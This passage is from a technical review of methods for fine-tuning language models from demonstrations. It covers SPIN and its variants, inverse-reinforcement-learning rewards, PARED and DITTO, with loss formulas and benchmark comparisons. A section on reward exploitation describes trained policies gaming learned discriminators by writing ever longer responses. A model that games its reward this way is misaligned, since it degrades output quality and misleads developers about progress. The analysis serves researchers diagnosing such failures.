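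*Triplets Better Than Pairs* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a related mismatch between reward and probability. During the second round of SPIN on zephyr, in nearly half of the training examples, the demonstration had a higher implicit reward than the model's own response but a lower probability. The model samples its responses according to their probabilities, so a high reward for the demonstration doesn't make the model likely to write anything like it.

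This finding shows that the model has not yet matched the demonstrator, but it doesn't show that training is moving in the wrong direction. A model naturally gives fairly high probability to text it has just sampled, and would normally give less to someone else's text even before SPIN. The implicit reward measures the change in probability since the last round, so it can be positive while the demonstration is still less probable than the model's own response. A fall in the demonstration's probability is stronger evidence of a fault.

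### Why later rounds can make the model worse

The two groups also found that SPIN's average score could fall from one round to the next. Their alternatives improved more steadily:

| Average over ten benchmarks (%) | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, SPIN | 48.42 | 48.51 | 47.82 | 49.33 | 48.61 | 48.57 |
| Mistral-7B, SPACE | 48.42 | 50.18 | 51.48 | 51.83 | 52.03 | 52.43 |
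| Zephyr-7B, SPIN | 38.56 | 40.07 | 39.84 | 41.14 | 40.92 | 40.62 |
| Zephyr-7B, T-SPIN | 38.56 | 39.75 | 42.56 | 42.79 | 43.23 | 43.47 |

The Mistral and zephyr rows come from different papers with different sets of benchmarks, so only rows for the same model are comparable. SPIN may have done poorly on Mistral-7B partly because the researchers started from the pretrained model, whereas SPIN is designed for a model that has already been through SFT.

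Both papers attribute unstable training to a signal that vanishes as the model improves. If the model's response is identical to the demonstration, g is zero and the loss is ln 2 for every possible policy, so the objective no longer constrains the model.

The argument holds for a single identical pair but not for the average over many pairs. Suppose the model already matches a demonstrator who gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10%. Then 82% of the pairs contain the same answer twice and have no effect on training. In 9%, the demonstration is the common answer and the sample is the rare one, and in the other 9% the reverse is true. Any change that lowers the loss on one of these groups raises it by more on the other, so the average loss is lowest when the model doesn't change. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* proves this in general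 for the losses it considers. Every policy would be equally good only if the loss were linear.

The overshoot at λ = 0.1 suggests that overly large updates may also cause the declines. The original SPIN experiment raised λ and lowered the learning rate in later rounds, and its average never declined. Whatever their cause, the declines mean that a developer can't count on another round improving the model.

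T-SPIN, the method of Wang, Sun and colleagues, adds a third response, y₀, from the model as it was before the first round. Its loss is

L_T-SPIN(θ) = ℓ(α log π_θ(y|x) − α log π_θ(y′|x)) + β ℓ(α log π_θ(y′|x) − α log π_θ(y₀|x))

where ℓ(z) = log(1 + e^(−z)), α is 1 and β is 0.1 from the second round on. The first term ranks the demonstration above the latest response. The second ranks the latest response above the original one, so it still supplies a signal when the first has little left to teach. T-SPIN also drops the reference model, which means that a response with a higher reward always has a higher probability.

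Removing the reference may cause training to favour longer responses for reasons unrelated to quality. Long responses usually have much lower probabilities than short ones, so if a demonstration is long and the model's response is short, the loss will be large even when both are equally good for their length.

An ablation, which removes one part of a method to measure its effect, supports using the original responses. Without the second term, the average after five rounds was 41.79% instead of 43.47%. This variant's average fell in only one round, the second, by 0.30 points. Later rounds brought little improvement but no collapse, even though the variant could learn only from the supposedly vanishing signal.

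Wang, Chen and colleagues tried to get more from the same demonstrations by generating several responses to each, which gives the model more examples of its own habits but no new information about the demonstrator. In the first round, three responses per demonstration gave an average of 51.25%, compared with 50.18% for one. By the third round, one and three responses both gave 51.83%, and seven gave 51.75%. Each round took about 4 hours with one response, 11 with three and 18 with seven.

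### Limiting the reward

SPIN assumes that a demonstration is better than the model's response to the same prompt. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* that the two may be equally good, or the model's response may be better. This should become more common as models improve. UltraChat's responses came from older OpenAI models, and a recent model may often write better ones. Training it to prefer the demonstration then teaches it to imitate the source, including the source's weaknesses. This is a problem for a general assistant but not for a model meant to copy one person's style.

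A mistaken pair does more harm when nothing limits the implicit reward. If each prompt has one demonstration and one different sample, SPIN can always reduce the loss by widening the gap between their implicit rewards, so no finite reward minimizes the loss. A large model could lower the loss on such pairs by exploiting accidental differences in wording.

Li, Zhang and colleagues propose self-play imitation fine-tuning (SPIF), which gives both rewards a fixed target. Leaving out an additional penalty on large updates, its loss is

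L_SPIF(θ) = ½ [β log (π_θ(y|x) / π_t(y|x)) − R]² + ½ [β log (π_θ(y′|x) / π_t(y′|x)) + R]²

The target reward is R for the demonstration and −R for the sample. If β and R are both 1, the loss is lowest when the demonstration is 2.7 times as probable as before and the sample is 37% as probable. Going beyond either target raises the loss. With the additional penalty, the loss is lowest at even smaller changes.

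The squares come from the objective behind the method. A scorer tries to give demonstrations higher rewards than the model's responses, but pays a price for the average squared reward. Setting the derivative to zero gives its best reward for any response:

r(x, y) = R × [π_E(y|x) − π_t(y|x)] / [π_E(y|x) + π_t(y|x)]

This reward is R for a response that only the demonstrator would give, −R for one that only the model would give, and zero for one that both are equally likely to give. In the earlier example with two responses, where the demonstrator's probabilities are (0.9, 0.1) and the model's are (0.5, 0.5), the rewards are 0.29R and −0.67R. The largest advantage the scorer can achieve is a form of chi-squared divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. Here, the two distributions are the demonstrator's and an equal mixture of the demonstrator's and the model's, which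 keeps the divergence bounded.

SPIN's ideal score, log [π_E(y|x) / π_t(y|x)], is also zero when the demonstrator and the model are equally likely to give a response. The two methods therefore treat ambiguous responses alike if the demonstrator's full distribution is known. SPIF's advantage should appear with real data, where a single demonstration makes the demonstrator look completely certain and only SPIF limits how far this can push the model.

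Li, Zhang and colleagues also prove that after K rounds, the gap between the players' results and the equilibrium of the game is at most proportional to R²/√K, where R is the limit on the reward. A smaller limit therefore gives a better guarantee. But a weaker guarantee for SPIN doesn't prove that SPIN learns more slowly. The theorem also applies to the average of the models from all rounds, whereas developers use the last one.

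The measurements are consistent with the theory but don't prove it. When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B, the size of SPIN's gradient began near 10,000 and quickly fell to about 0.0001, while SPIF's stayed between about 10 and 100. SPIN's loss explains the fall because it weights each pair by 1 / (1 + e^g), which drops to about 0.00005 when g reaches 10. As a result, the model learns almost nothing more from a pair once it can easily tell the demonstration from its old response.

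The main experiment used 50,000 UltraChat demonstrations, three rounds and five random seeds. The averages below cover ARC, MMLU, HellaSwag and Winogrande:

| Average over four benchmarks (%) | Qwen3-4B | Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 63.2 | 63.2 | 72.9 |
| SFT | 64.9 | 64.3 | 73.3 |
| SPIN | 64.8 | 64.5 | 73.4 |
| SPACE | 65.7 | 64.8 | 73.6 |
| SPIF | 66.7 | 65.5 | 74.0 |

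SPIF scored highest on every model, but its lead over SFT shrank from 1.8 points on Qwen3-4B to 0.7 on Qwen3-14B. Li, Zhang and colleagues use four multiple-choice benchmarks to assess instruction following, but these tests can't measure whether the model's own answers became more useful or closer to the demonstrations.

### SPIN against ordinary SFT

SPIN and SFT were within 0.2 points of each other on all three models in the SPIF experiment, but in the original study SPIN gained five points and another epoch of SFT lowered the average. Zhang and colleagues, who used SPIN as a baseline in *Self-Rewarding PPO*, also found no advantage. On Mistral-7B, SPIN averaged 28.29% over GSM8k, GPQA, IFEval and AlpacaEval, compared with 29.96% for two epochs of SFT. Most of those tests require written answers, so the multiple-choice format doesn't explain why SPIN showed no benefit.

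The quality of the SFT baseline probably explains part of the disagreement, since a poorly tuned baseline can make almost any alternative look good. In the original study, one more epoch on UltraChat200k lowered zephyr's GSM8k score from 26.76% to 25.85%. Wang, Sun and colleagues gave the same model two more epochs on the same dataset and report a rise from 25.85% to 42.25%, higher than SPIN or T-SPIN reached in any round. One extra epoch is unlikely to explain such opposite results, so other settings must have mattered.

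T-SPIN still scored higher on average than this stronger baseline, 43.47% against 42.01%, with only a quarter as many demonstrations. About four fifths of that lead comes from IFEval, which tests instruction following and where T-SPIN scored 31.08% and SFT 19.31%. The starting score was only 2.76%, strikingly low for a model that had already learned to follow instructions, so some of the gain may come from adapting to the test's prompt format.

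Training both methods on the same demonstrations is a fairer test of data efficiency. With 50,000 demonstrations, T-SPIN averaged 42.56% after two rounds, and SFT averaged 40.65% after two epochs. T-SPIN still used more computation, but a developer with few demonstrations and enough computing time might accept that.

It is uncertain how well this carries over to a few hundred demonstrations. The smallest subsets in the SPIN, SPACE and T-SPIN experiments had 12,000 to 14,000 demonstrations, and all three methods did better with more. Shaikh and colleagues, by contrast, ran SPIN on only seven texts per author. With few prompts, a large model could learn to tell each demonstration from its own response by memorising the demonstration. Sampling new responses in every round would do little to prevent this, because the demonstrations stay the same.

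## Inferring a reward from demonstrations and optimising it

Self-play methods have no reward separate from the model they train, and they can use only prompts that come with a demonstration. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) can instead produce a separate reward function that scores any response to any prompt. A developer can use this function to pick the best of several samples or to train the model further on prompts that have no demonstration, which is useful when demonstrations are scarce. However, the function may reward an incidental property of the demonstrations, and further training would then make the model's responses show more and more of that property.

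### The two-level problem

Li and colleagues, whose IRFT method starts from the same idea, write the task as one optimisation problem inside another. The outer problem chooses the reward, and the inner one finds the best policy for it under the usual KL penalty:

maximise over r: E[log π_r(y|x)], where π_r is the policy that maximises E[r(x, ỹ)] − β D_KL(π‖π_ref)

As before, y is a demonstration and ỹ is a sample from the policy.

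Zeng and colleagues connect the inner problem to older models of human choice, some of them built to explain how people in cities choose between means of transport. In these models, a person doesn't always take the option with the highest reward, because the models penalise departures from a default behaviour. They note as a limitation that such a model assumes a complete list of the available options, which for a demonstrator would mean every possible response to the prompt.

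Solving the two problems directly would be too expensive for a language model, because standard methods for nested problems need second derivatives. But the best policy for any reward has a known form, the reference probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and normalised by Z(x), so the log-probability of a demonstration is

log π_r(y|x) = log π_ref(y|x) + r(x, y)/β − log Z(x)

The first term doesn't depend on the reward. The quantity log Z(x) is the highest value that any policy can reach on E[r(x, ỹ)]/β − D_KL(π‖π_ref). Substituting this gives a problem with two opposing sides:

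maximise over r, minimise over π: E[(r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))/β + D_KL(π‖π_ref)]

Reward training raises the scores of demonstrations relative to the policy's own responses. Policy training favours responses that score well without departing far from the reference policy. Ordinary reward models are also trained on the difference between two scores, but a judge decides which response is worse. Here the second response comes from the policy and is assumed to be worse.

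In the earlier example of a prompt with two possible responses, the reference model's probabilities are (0.5, 0.5) and the demonstrator's are (0.9, 0.1). Suppose β is 1. Both rewards start at zero, so the best policy is the reference model. The demonstrator gives the first response 40 percentage points more often than this policy does, so a reward update with step size 1 moves the rewards to 0.4 and −0.4. The best policy for these rewards is (0.69, 0.31). The gap is now 21 percentage points, so the next update is smaller and leads to (0.77, 0.23). With further updates, the difference between the rewards converges to ln 9, or about 2.2, at which point the policy matches the demonstrator.

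With a single demonstration per prompt and no limit on the reward function, the policy would again approach the SFT solution. IRL's advantage over SFT must therefore come from something else, such as a limit on the reward function or the effect of using it to score new responses.

### Reward-learning fine-tuning

Reward-learning fine-tuning (RFT), the main algorithm of Li and colleagues for an explicit reward, alternates between the two sides. The current policy first writes responses to the training prompts. The reward model then takes K update steps in the direction

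(1/β) [∇r(x, y) − ∇r(x, ỹ)]

After that, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to the new reward, and the cycle starts again. The algorithm runs for T cycles.

Li and colleagues prove that the algorithm approaches a stationary point, where small changes to the reward no longer make the demonstrations more probable. The expected squared gradient falls to at most a constant times 1/√(TK) + 1/T. But in their experiments they ran a single cycle (T = 1), training the reward model on the whole dataset and then training the policy once. The second term in the bound then stays at 1, so the theorem doesn't show that the version they tested gets close to a stationary point.

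With only a single cycle, the reward model and the policy also no longer train against each other. While the policy stays fixed, the objective rises in proportion to the gap between the two scores, and nothing in the formula limits that gap. The developer has to keep the scores reasonable by controlling the length of training or building limits into the reward model. RFT also needs a lot of memory and time, similar to ordinary RLHF. It holds both a reward model and a policy in memory and takes about as long as two rounds of SFT plus the time to generate responses.

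To test RFT, Li and colleagues used Pythia-1.4B as the policy and Pythia-1B as the reward model. They first fine-tuned the policy for up to ten epochs on the preferred responses in Anthropic-HH, a dataset of about 160,000 preference pairs on helpfulness and harmlessness. They then used a separate 7-billion-parameter reward model to select the 10,000 highest-scoring responses, which served as the demonstrations for both further SFT and RFT. They also used this larger model to grade the results, and RFT scored higher than SFT on average and won more direct comparisons.

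The same model selected the demonstrations and graded the answers. This doesn't automatically favour RFT, since SFT trained on the same selection. But RFT also learned a reward from responses the grader had rated highly and trained the policy to score well on it, so it may have picked up the grader's biases more strongly than SFT did. The experiment doesn't show whether people would prefer the answers. It also provides little evidence about small datasets, because the starting model had already trained on all the preferred responses.

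### Rewarding authorship instead of quality

In the two-response example, the inferred reward depends on how much more often the demonstrator gives a response than the reference model does, not on how good the response is. Suppose the demonstrator uses two equally good phrasings half the time each, while the reference model uses the first 99% of the time and the second 1%. For the policy to match the demonstrator, the reward must score the second phrasing 4.6β higher than the first, solely because the reference model rarely uses it.

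Methods that use a discriminator have the same property. If D is the probability a perfect discriminator assigns to a response being a demonstration, then log D − log(1 − D) equals the log of the ratio of the demonstrator's probability for the response to the model's. Sun and van der Schaar (2024) use this quantity as a reward in *InverseRLignment*, and warn that a discriminator may rely mainly on differences such as verb choice or response format.

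An inferred reward can rank a wrong answer above a correct one because of its opening phrase. As a rough example, suppose 95% of demonstrations open with a certain phrase but only 5% of the model's responses do, and that 90% of demonstrations are correct compared with 60% of the model's responses. If the two properties are independent, the phrase adds 2.9 to the reward and its absence subtracts 2.9. A correct answer adds 0.4 and a wrong one subtracts 1.4. A wrong answer with the phrase therefore scores 1.6, and a correct answer without it scores −2.5.

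Rewarding the phrase isn't entirely wrong if the goal is imitation, since a perfect imitator would also use it. It becomes harmful when the developer keeps optimising the same reward after the model has learned the phrase, or uses the reward to choose between answers.

An experiment by Wiliński and colleagues illustrates the difference between recognising which model wrote an answer and judging how good the answer is. They trained discriminators to separate demonstrations written by GPT-5.1 from responses by GPT-OSS-20B. On held-out data, a random demonstration scored higher than a random GPT-OSS-20B response 83% of the time for answers to adults and 91% for answers to children. The researchers then used the discriminators to choose the best of 16 responses from GPT-OSS-20B. A judge preferred the chosen response to a random alternative in 54.1% of decided cases for adults and 62.7% for children.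 They suggest, plausibly, that the 16 candidates were too similar for selection to help much. But a discriminator that relies on differences between the two models would also be of little use for ranking responses that all come from one of them.

Sun and van der Schaar propose avoiding this problem by changing what the discriminator compares. They first run SFT on the demonstrations, then train the discriminator to distinguish the SFT model's responses from the initial model's, without using the demonstrations. Both sets of responses come from nearly the same model, so many of the accidental differences disappear. Comparing the demonstrations with the SFT model's responses should work worst, because SFT has already removed much of the difference in quality, so the remaining differences mostly reflect where the responses came from.

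They tested this on the harmlessness and helpfulness prompts of Anthropic-HH, with GPT-2 as the initial model for the first task and the 2-billion-parameter Gemma for the second. GPT-4 wrote 25,600 demonstrations for harmlessness and 42,700 for helpfulness. The discriminator that compared SFT responses with initial ones chose better responses than either discriminator trained on the demonstrations directly, according to publicly available reward models. GPT-4 then compared its choices with those of two alternatives:

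| Responses chosen by the SFT-versus-initial reward | Win | Tie | Lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, against plain SFT | 67.7% | 14.7% | 17.6% |
| Harmlessness, against choices by a preference-trained reward model | 42.2% | 35.1% | 22.7% |
| Helpfulness, against plain SFT | 93.2% | 3.9% | 2.9% |
| Helpfulness, against choices by a preference-trained reward model | 31.8% | 29.8% | 38.3% |

The reward used no preference data but did about as well as one trained on it. GPT-4 both wrote the demonstrations and judged the results, so part of the success may reflect a bias towards its own style. The comparison with plain SFT is also uneven, because selecting with the reward uses many samples per prompt and SFT uses only one. Sun and van der Schaar did not train a policy on the reward, so the experiment does not show whether it would remain reliable under the stronger optimisation of reinforcement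 learning.

The remedy is limited because the discriminator can reward only what distinguishes the SFT model from the initial one. If SFT on a few hundred demonstrations did not teach the model some quality of those demonstrations, the discriminator won't reward that quality either.

### Self-Rewarding PPO

A perfect discriminator between the SFT model and the initial model would output the log-ratio of their probabilities. Both models are available, so a developer can compute this ratio without training a discriminator at all. Zhang and colleagues do so in Self-Rewarding PPO, which uses the reward

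r(x, y) = log [π_SFT(y|x) / π_PT(y|x)]

where π_PT is the pretrained model. A response earns a positive reward if SFT made it more probable. The method then trains the SFT model on this reward with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. The reward requires only a prompt and a response, so training can continue on prompts without demonstrations.

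What the method aims at depends on the KL penalty, and Zhang and colleagues don't specify the reference model. If it is the SFT model, as is usual, the best policy is

π_opt(y|x) ∝ π_SFT(y|x) × [π_SFT(y|x) / π_PT(y|x)]^(1/λ)

where λ is the weight of the penalty. Suppose the pretrained model gives two responses probabilities of (0.5, 0.5) and SFT has moved them to (0.8, 0.2). With λ = 1, the best policy is (0.94, 0.06). It continues in the direction that SFT took and goes further. Zhang and colleagues set λ to 0.2 or 0.5, which would give about (0.9998, 0.0002) or (0.98, 0.02) if training reached the optimum. Taking the pretrained model as the reference would also carry the policy beyond the SFT model at these settings, though less far.

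The method therefore extrapolates. It adds no new information about the demonstrator for a given prompt, and if the demonstrator did give the second response 20% of the time, the policy overshoots. Extrapolation can still help if SFT stopped short of the desired behaviour, or if it changed the model's answers less on new prompts than on training prompts.

In the main experiment, the researchers ran SFT on TULU-v2-mix and then PPO on prompts from UltraFeedback. Mistral-7B's average over the four benchmarks rose from 29.96% to 32.43%. The individual scores for both models were:

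| Score (%) | Mistral-7B, SFT | Mistral-7B, then PPO | Llama3-8B, SFT | Llama3-8B, then PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, loose scoring | 42.45 | 47.60 | 28.42 | 41.49 |
| GPQA, with written reasoning | 23.88 | 24.33 | 25.67 | 18.30 |
| GPQA, direct answer | 26.34 | 26.56 | 29.69 | 30.13 |
| AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | 8.95 | 12.47 | 9.48 | 11.86 |
| AlpacaEval, not adjusted | 4.60 | 13.23 | 4.97 | 7.95 |

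About three fifths of Mistral's average gain comes from AlpacaEval, and most of the rest from IFEval. Its score on the GSM8K mathematics problems barely changed (46.47% to 46.93%). Llama improved a lot at following instructions, but it lost more than seven points on science questions with written reasoning. Zhang and colleagues overlook that loss when they write that the method beat SFT on every benchmark for Llama.

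For Llama, they also ran PPO with a publicly available reward model trained on preferences. This raised the IFEval score only to 31.06%, compared with 41.49% for the log-ratio reward. They suggest that a reward derived from the model itself is more sensitive to small changes in its responses. However, the preference-based run made two passes over the prompts, while the log-ratio run made three.

The method also partly reversed the damage from the second round of SFT on 9,000 GPT-4 demonstrations. PPO raised Mistral's GSM8K score from 35.18% to 41.39% and Llama's from 47.31% to 53.22%. Extrapolation alone would not predict this, because both models were slightly worse at mathematics after SFT than before any fine-tuning, and continuing in the same direction should have made them worse still. Training on sampled responses may have made the models finish solutions in the expected form more consistently,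 but the experiment didn't test that.

None of these runs started from a small set of demonstrations, although Zhang and colleagues present the method as especially useful when good demonstrations are scarce. They caution that the reward generalises less well to new prompts if SFT overfits, the data are poor, or the pretrained model is weak. If SFT runs for many epochs on a few hundred demonstrations, the log-ratio could reward their particular wordings on unrelated prompts. A developer with so few demonstrations could check the reward on a handful of known good and bad answers before training on it.

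### A reward built from eight features

A discriminator with access to the full text can use any difference between authors, including ones that no developer would want to reward. Wiliński and colleagues restrict what it can see. Their method, PARED, describes each response by eight numbers:

- scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, both from the model Gemma-3-27B
- the proportions of five topics, which a statistical topic model estimates from the words in the response
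- the length in tokens, divided by 2,048

A logistic discriminator takes these eight features, their squares and their pairwise products, so it has 44 weights and a constant. It cannot detect a favourite verb unless the verb affects one of the features. This also limits what PARED can imitate. For example, it cannot learn a dry sense of humour from the demonstrations, because the features don't measure it.

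Having so few weights should help with small datasets, because a model with 44 weights cannot memorise hundreds of demonstrations. If the demonstrations and the policy's responses have the same averages for all 44 quantities, the discriminator can do no better than chance and the reward becomes constant. PARED therefore trains the policy to match these averages, which is a much weaker requirement than matching the full distribution of responses.

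PARED uses log D as the reward, with a KL penalty during reinforcement learning. This reward limits the benefit of resembling the demonstrator ever more closely. Raising D from 0.90 to 0.99 adds only 0.10, whereas Sun and van der Schaar's reward would rise by 2.40. PARED regularly refits the discriminator on recent responses as the policy changes, so that the discriminator stops rewarding differences that no longer exist.

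In the main experiment, a single model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, was trained to answer the same prompts differently for adults and for children. GPT-5.1 wrote the demonstrations, and each audience had its own discriminator. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the trained model's answers with the original model's, judging each pair in both orders. If the two judgments disagreed, the pair was counted as a tie and left out of the win rates.

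| Win rate against the original model | Demonstrations | Without SFT first | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT alone | 4,000 | | 79.0% |
| DPO, demonstrations preferred to the model's responses | 4,000 | 46.9% | 82.0% |
| Reinforcement learning on Gemma's two scores | 4,000 | 72.4% | 73.8% |
| PARED | 4,000 | 72.1% | 85.8% |
| SFT alone | 500 | | 57.9% |
| PARED | 500 | 64.6% | 65.5% |

PARED added about seven points to SFT with both 500 and 4,000 demonstrations. With 500, PARED alone did almost as well as PARED combined with SFT, but with 4,000, PARED alone did much worse than SFT. One explanation is that eight features capture only part of what the demonstrations contain, and that SFT can learn the rest from 4,000 examples but much less of it from 500.

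The SFT baseline for 500 demonstrations could be weaker than it needs to be. Wiliński and colleagues chose the SFT checkpoint by validation loss, whereas PARED ran for 1,250 updates regardless of dataset size. Kopiczko and colleagues found that choosing by validation loss stops training too early on reasoning tasks, but it is unknown whether this also holds for conversational answers.

Another doubt concerns the two scores from Gemma-3-27B, which is nine times the size of the policy. These scores reflect judgements about quality that are not in the demonstrations. Rewarding the average of the two scores, without the discriminator, brought the model without SFT to 72.4%, the same as PARED within the margin of error. In that setting, the demonstrations apparently added nothing to Gemma's scores.

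Two other comparisons are more favourable to PARED. After SFT, using Gemma's scores directly as the reward made the model worse, while PARED improved it, so learning from the demonstrations how to weigh the features mattered. When the researchers removed length from the features, PARED reached 84.6% without SFT, above both SFT alone and Gemma's scores alone. This is the study's best evidence that a reward derived from demonstrations can do more than reproduce a larger model's scores.

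The results for other models and prompts are uneven. With Gemma-3-4B as the policy, SFT did no better than the original model (50.1%). PARED after SFT reached 61.8%, but rewarding the two scores directly reached 75.9%. With Qwen on UltraFeedback prompts and demonstrations from DeepSeek-V3.2, PARED did better without SFT (71.7%) than after it (66.6%), and both beat SFT alone (56.1%).

It is also unclear whether PARED improves models by making them more like the demonstrator. Without SFT, PARED reduced the distance between Qwen's feature distribution and that of the demonstrations by 69% on the main task and 78% on UltraFeedback. For Gemma-3-4B, the distance fell by only 10%. Applied after SFT, PARED achieved its highest win rate, but the distance grew. The judge may therefore have preferred these responses for qualities that the reward favoured but that were weaker in the demonstrations. Wiliński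 and colleagues acknowledge that they used a single model as the judge and that their margins of error do not cover variation between training runs.

### How training exploits the reward

Reinforcement learning moves the policy towards the responses that score highest, which may lie outside the range where the reward is accurate. Researchers call this reward exploitation or over-optimisation, and the usual example in this literature is response length.

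Wiliński and colleagues fitted the discriminator once and then froze it. In the run that started from the SFT model, the average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the demonstrations averaged 532. The discriminator's weights show why longer responses scored higher. For adults, it gave length a weight of 2.57 and squared length a weight of 2.75. Leaving aside the interaction terms, growing from 574 to 1,480 tokens multiplies the odds that the discriminator assigns to "demonstration" by about 11.

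By the end, the discriminator scored a random demonstration higher than a random response from the policy only 7.6% of the time. It rated the model's overlong answers as more typical of GPT-5.1 than GPT-5.1's own. A rate far below 50% is a useful warning sign for developers, because successful imitation should bring the rate close to 50% and can't push it much lower. The policy's win rate was 58.1%, far lower than SFT alone had achieved.

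Refitting the discriminator during training prevented this. Responses stayed near 648 tokens, demonstrations outscored the policy's responses 54% of the time, and the win rate was 85.8%. Once the policy's responses are longer than the demonstrations, a refitted discriminator treats length as a sign that the policy wrote the response and penalises it. Leaving length out of the features worked almost as well. The win rate after SFT was then 83.7% with a frozen discriminator and 84.6% with a refitted one, so refitting mattered mainly because the features included length, which was easy to exploit.

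A developer can inspect 44 weights and notice that the weight on length is large. With a neural reward model, such as the one in RFT, the same fault would be harder to find before training.

Responses also grew longer and longer in an early version of Zhang and colleagues' Self-Rewarding PPO, which gave every token its own log-ratio as a reward. Almost all of these rewards were positive. This is expected, because the average log-ratio over tokens sampled from the SFT model is a KL divergence, which cannot be negative. For example, if SFT changed the probabilities of two possible tokens from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.6, 0.4), the average reward per sampled token would be 0.02. A response of 100 such tokens would then receive a total reward of about 2, and an equally good response of 300 tokens would receive about 6.

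Zhang and colleagues instead added up the log-ratios and gave the whole sum as a reward at the end of the response, which they report stopped the uncontrolled growth in length. But the sum is the same either way, and they did not discount later rewards, so a longer response still receives a higher reward on average. The change probably works by altering how PPO assigns credit to individual tokens, and some of the incentive to produce longer responses may remain. The AlpacaEval results are consistent with this. After SFT on the additional 9,000 demonstrations, PPO raised Llama's unadjusted win rate from 14.29% to 23.48%, while its length-adjusted rate fell from 19.72% to 19.20%. Mistral's unadjusted rate rose from 16.21% to 21.18%, while its length-adjusted rate fell from 22.63% to 21.73%.

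A KL penalty reduces exploitation by penalising responses that are unlikely under the reference model, but it did not stop responses from getting longer in either experiment. Dividing the reward by the length would remove the advantage of long responses but could give short ones an advantage. For a developer with few demonstrations, the easiest safeguard is probably to compare simple statistics of the model's responses with those of the demonstrations throughout training, starting with length.

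### Finer and coarser rewards

The methods described so far give each response a single score. In *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024) studied IRL as an alternative to maximum likelihood for training language models. Wiliński and colleagues place that work among formulations based on occupancy measures, which describe how often a policy reaches each partial text and chooses each next token there. Matching the demonstrator's occupancy measure would allow a separate reward for every token, which would show where in a response the model went wrong. But few demonstrations pass through any particular partial text, so a token-level discriminator has very little data for each decision and many chances to learn accidental differences.

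Several newer methods change what the discriminator compares or when its score counts. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov's *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) introduced RARO for reasoning tasks where no program can check the answer. According to Wiliński and colleagues, it trains the policy together with a critic that compares a demonstrated answer with the policy's answer. Comparing two answers may be easier than scoring one alone, since both address the same question and differences in difficulty between prompts don't affect the comparison. The critic can still use style to distinguish the demonstrator's answer from the policy's.

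VARL, from *Right in the Right Way* (2026) by Damani, Puri and colleagues, is for tasks where a verifier exists but does not capture everything that matters. For instance, a program can confirm that code passes its tests, but not that it is readable. According to Wiliński and colleagues, VARL applies the discriminator's score only to outputs that have passed the verifier, so resembling the demonstrations cannot make up for a wrong answer. In VARL's experiments with stories, discriminators that read the full text exploited length and made training unstable, and summarised features worked better. This agrees with the results for PARED and suggests that length is a general weakness of such discriminators, not one specific to a particular set of features.

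*Matching Features, Not Tokens* (Jelassi, Kwun et al., 2026) proposes energy-based fine-tuning (EBFT), which takes features from the internal activations of a frozen language model and rewards the policy for bringing the average features of its responses closer to those of the demonstrations. This avoids training a discriminator alongside the policy. EBFT can represent more of a demonstrator's style than PARED because it uses far more features, but they have no names, so a developer cannot tell directly what the reward favours. In practice, EBFT also keeps the SFT loss in its objective.

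The simplest reward of this kind scores a response by its similarity to the demonstration for the same prompt, for example by the proportion of word sequences they share. It requires no training, and if the measure penalises extra words, a model cannot easily raise its score by writing long responses. But it works only on prompts with demonstrations, so it loses the main advantage of a reward function, and it gives a lower score to a good answer that uses different words.

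## Learning from fewer than ten demonstrations

Seven emails by one person contain too little text to train a reliable reward model, and a large model can memorise them. Shaikh and colleagues designed DITTO (Demonstration ITerated Task Optimization) for sets of this size. Like SPIN, it trains the model to prefer the demonstrations to its own responses, but it changes several details to reduce overfitting. The main alternative, which needs no training, is to paste the seven texts into a prompt and ask for an eighth in the same style.

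### How seven texts become thousands of pairs

DITTO starts from a model that already follows instructions and proceeds as follows:

1. The developer runs brief SFT on the demonstrations and stops when the loss on a batch approaches 1.00. If this is the average per token, the model then gives a demonstrated token a typical probability of about 37%, so it has not memorised the texts. A copy of this model serves as the reference from then on.
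2. The current model writes ten responses to the prompt of each demonstration.
3. The developer forms preference pairs and updates the model with DPO for ten steps, using about 24 pairs per step.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the model has had 40 updates. The older responses stay in the pool.

The pairs follow an assumed ranking, with the demonstrations at the top, then the latest model's responses, then earlier models' responses from newest to oldest. In each batch, 70% of the pairs compare a demonstration with a current response, 20% compare a demonstration with an older response, and 10% compare a newer response with an older one. The first ten steps must be an exception, since there are no older responses yet.

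With seven demonstrations, each round of sampling produces 70 responses, ten for each prompt, so four rounds produce 280 pairs that include a demonstration. Pairing responses to the same prompt from different rounds allows another 4,200 pairs, because there are six ways to choose two rounds and each choice gives 100 pairs per prompt. Training uses only about 960 pairs in total, and all the human writing in them comes from the seven demonstrations.

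No judge checks the ranking, and Shaikh and colleagues can't guarantee that each model is better than the one before, though they found that it usually was. The win rate dipped slightly in the second iteration, so the ranking probably puts the worse response first in some pairs.

### Imitating 20 authors

The main test used writing by ten students from a collection of emails and essays (CMCC) and ten journalists from a collection of news articles (CCAT). Each author's model started from Mistral 7B Instruct and learned from seven of that author's texts. GPT-4 then compared two generated texts with a text by the author and chose the generated text closer to the author's writing.

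| Average win rate against the other methods | CMCC | CCAT |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, prompt without examples | 27.33% | 18.06% |
| Mistral, author's texts in the prompt | 46.89% | 40.37% |
| GPT-4, prompt without examples | 31.89% | 19.35% |
| GPT-4, author's texts in the prompt | 63.89% | 53.70% |
| SPIN | 51.56% | 62.13% |
| SFT | 56.78% | 73.89% |
| DITTO | 71.67% | 82.50% |

These win rates are averages over six opponents, two of which were given none of the author's writing, so 71.67% is not DITTO's win rate against SFT. DITTO was significantly better than every other method except GPT-4 with examples on CMCC.

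DITTO's advantage over SFT on CMCC came partly from not failing badly for any author. SFT's win rate ranged from 18% for one student to 86% for another, while DITTO's stayed between 58% and 82%. SFT did better than DITTO for one student and equally well for another, but it failed badly for two.

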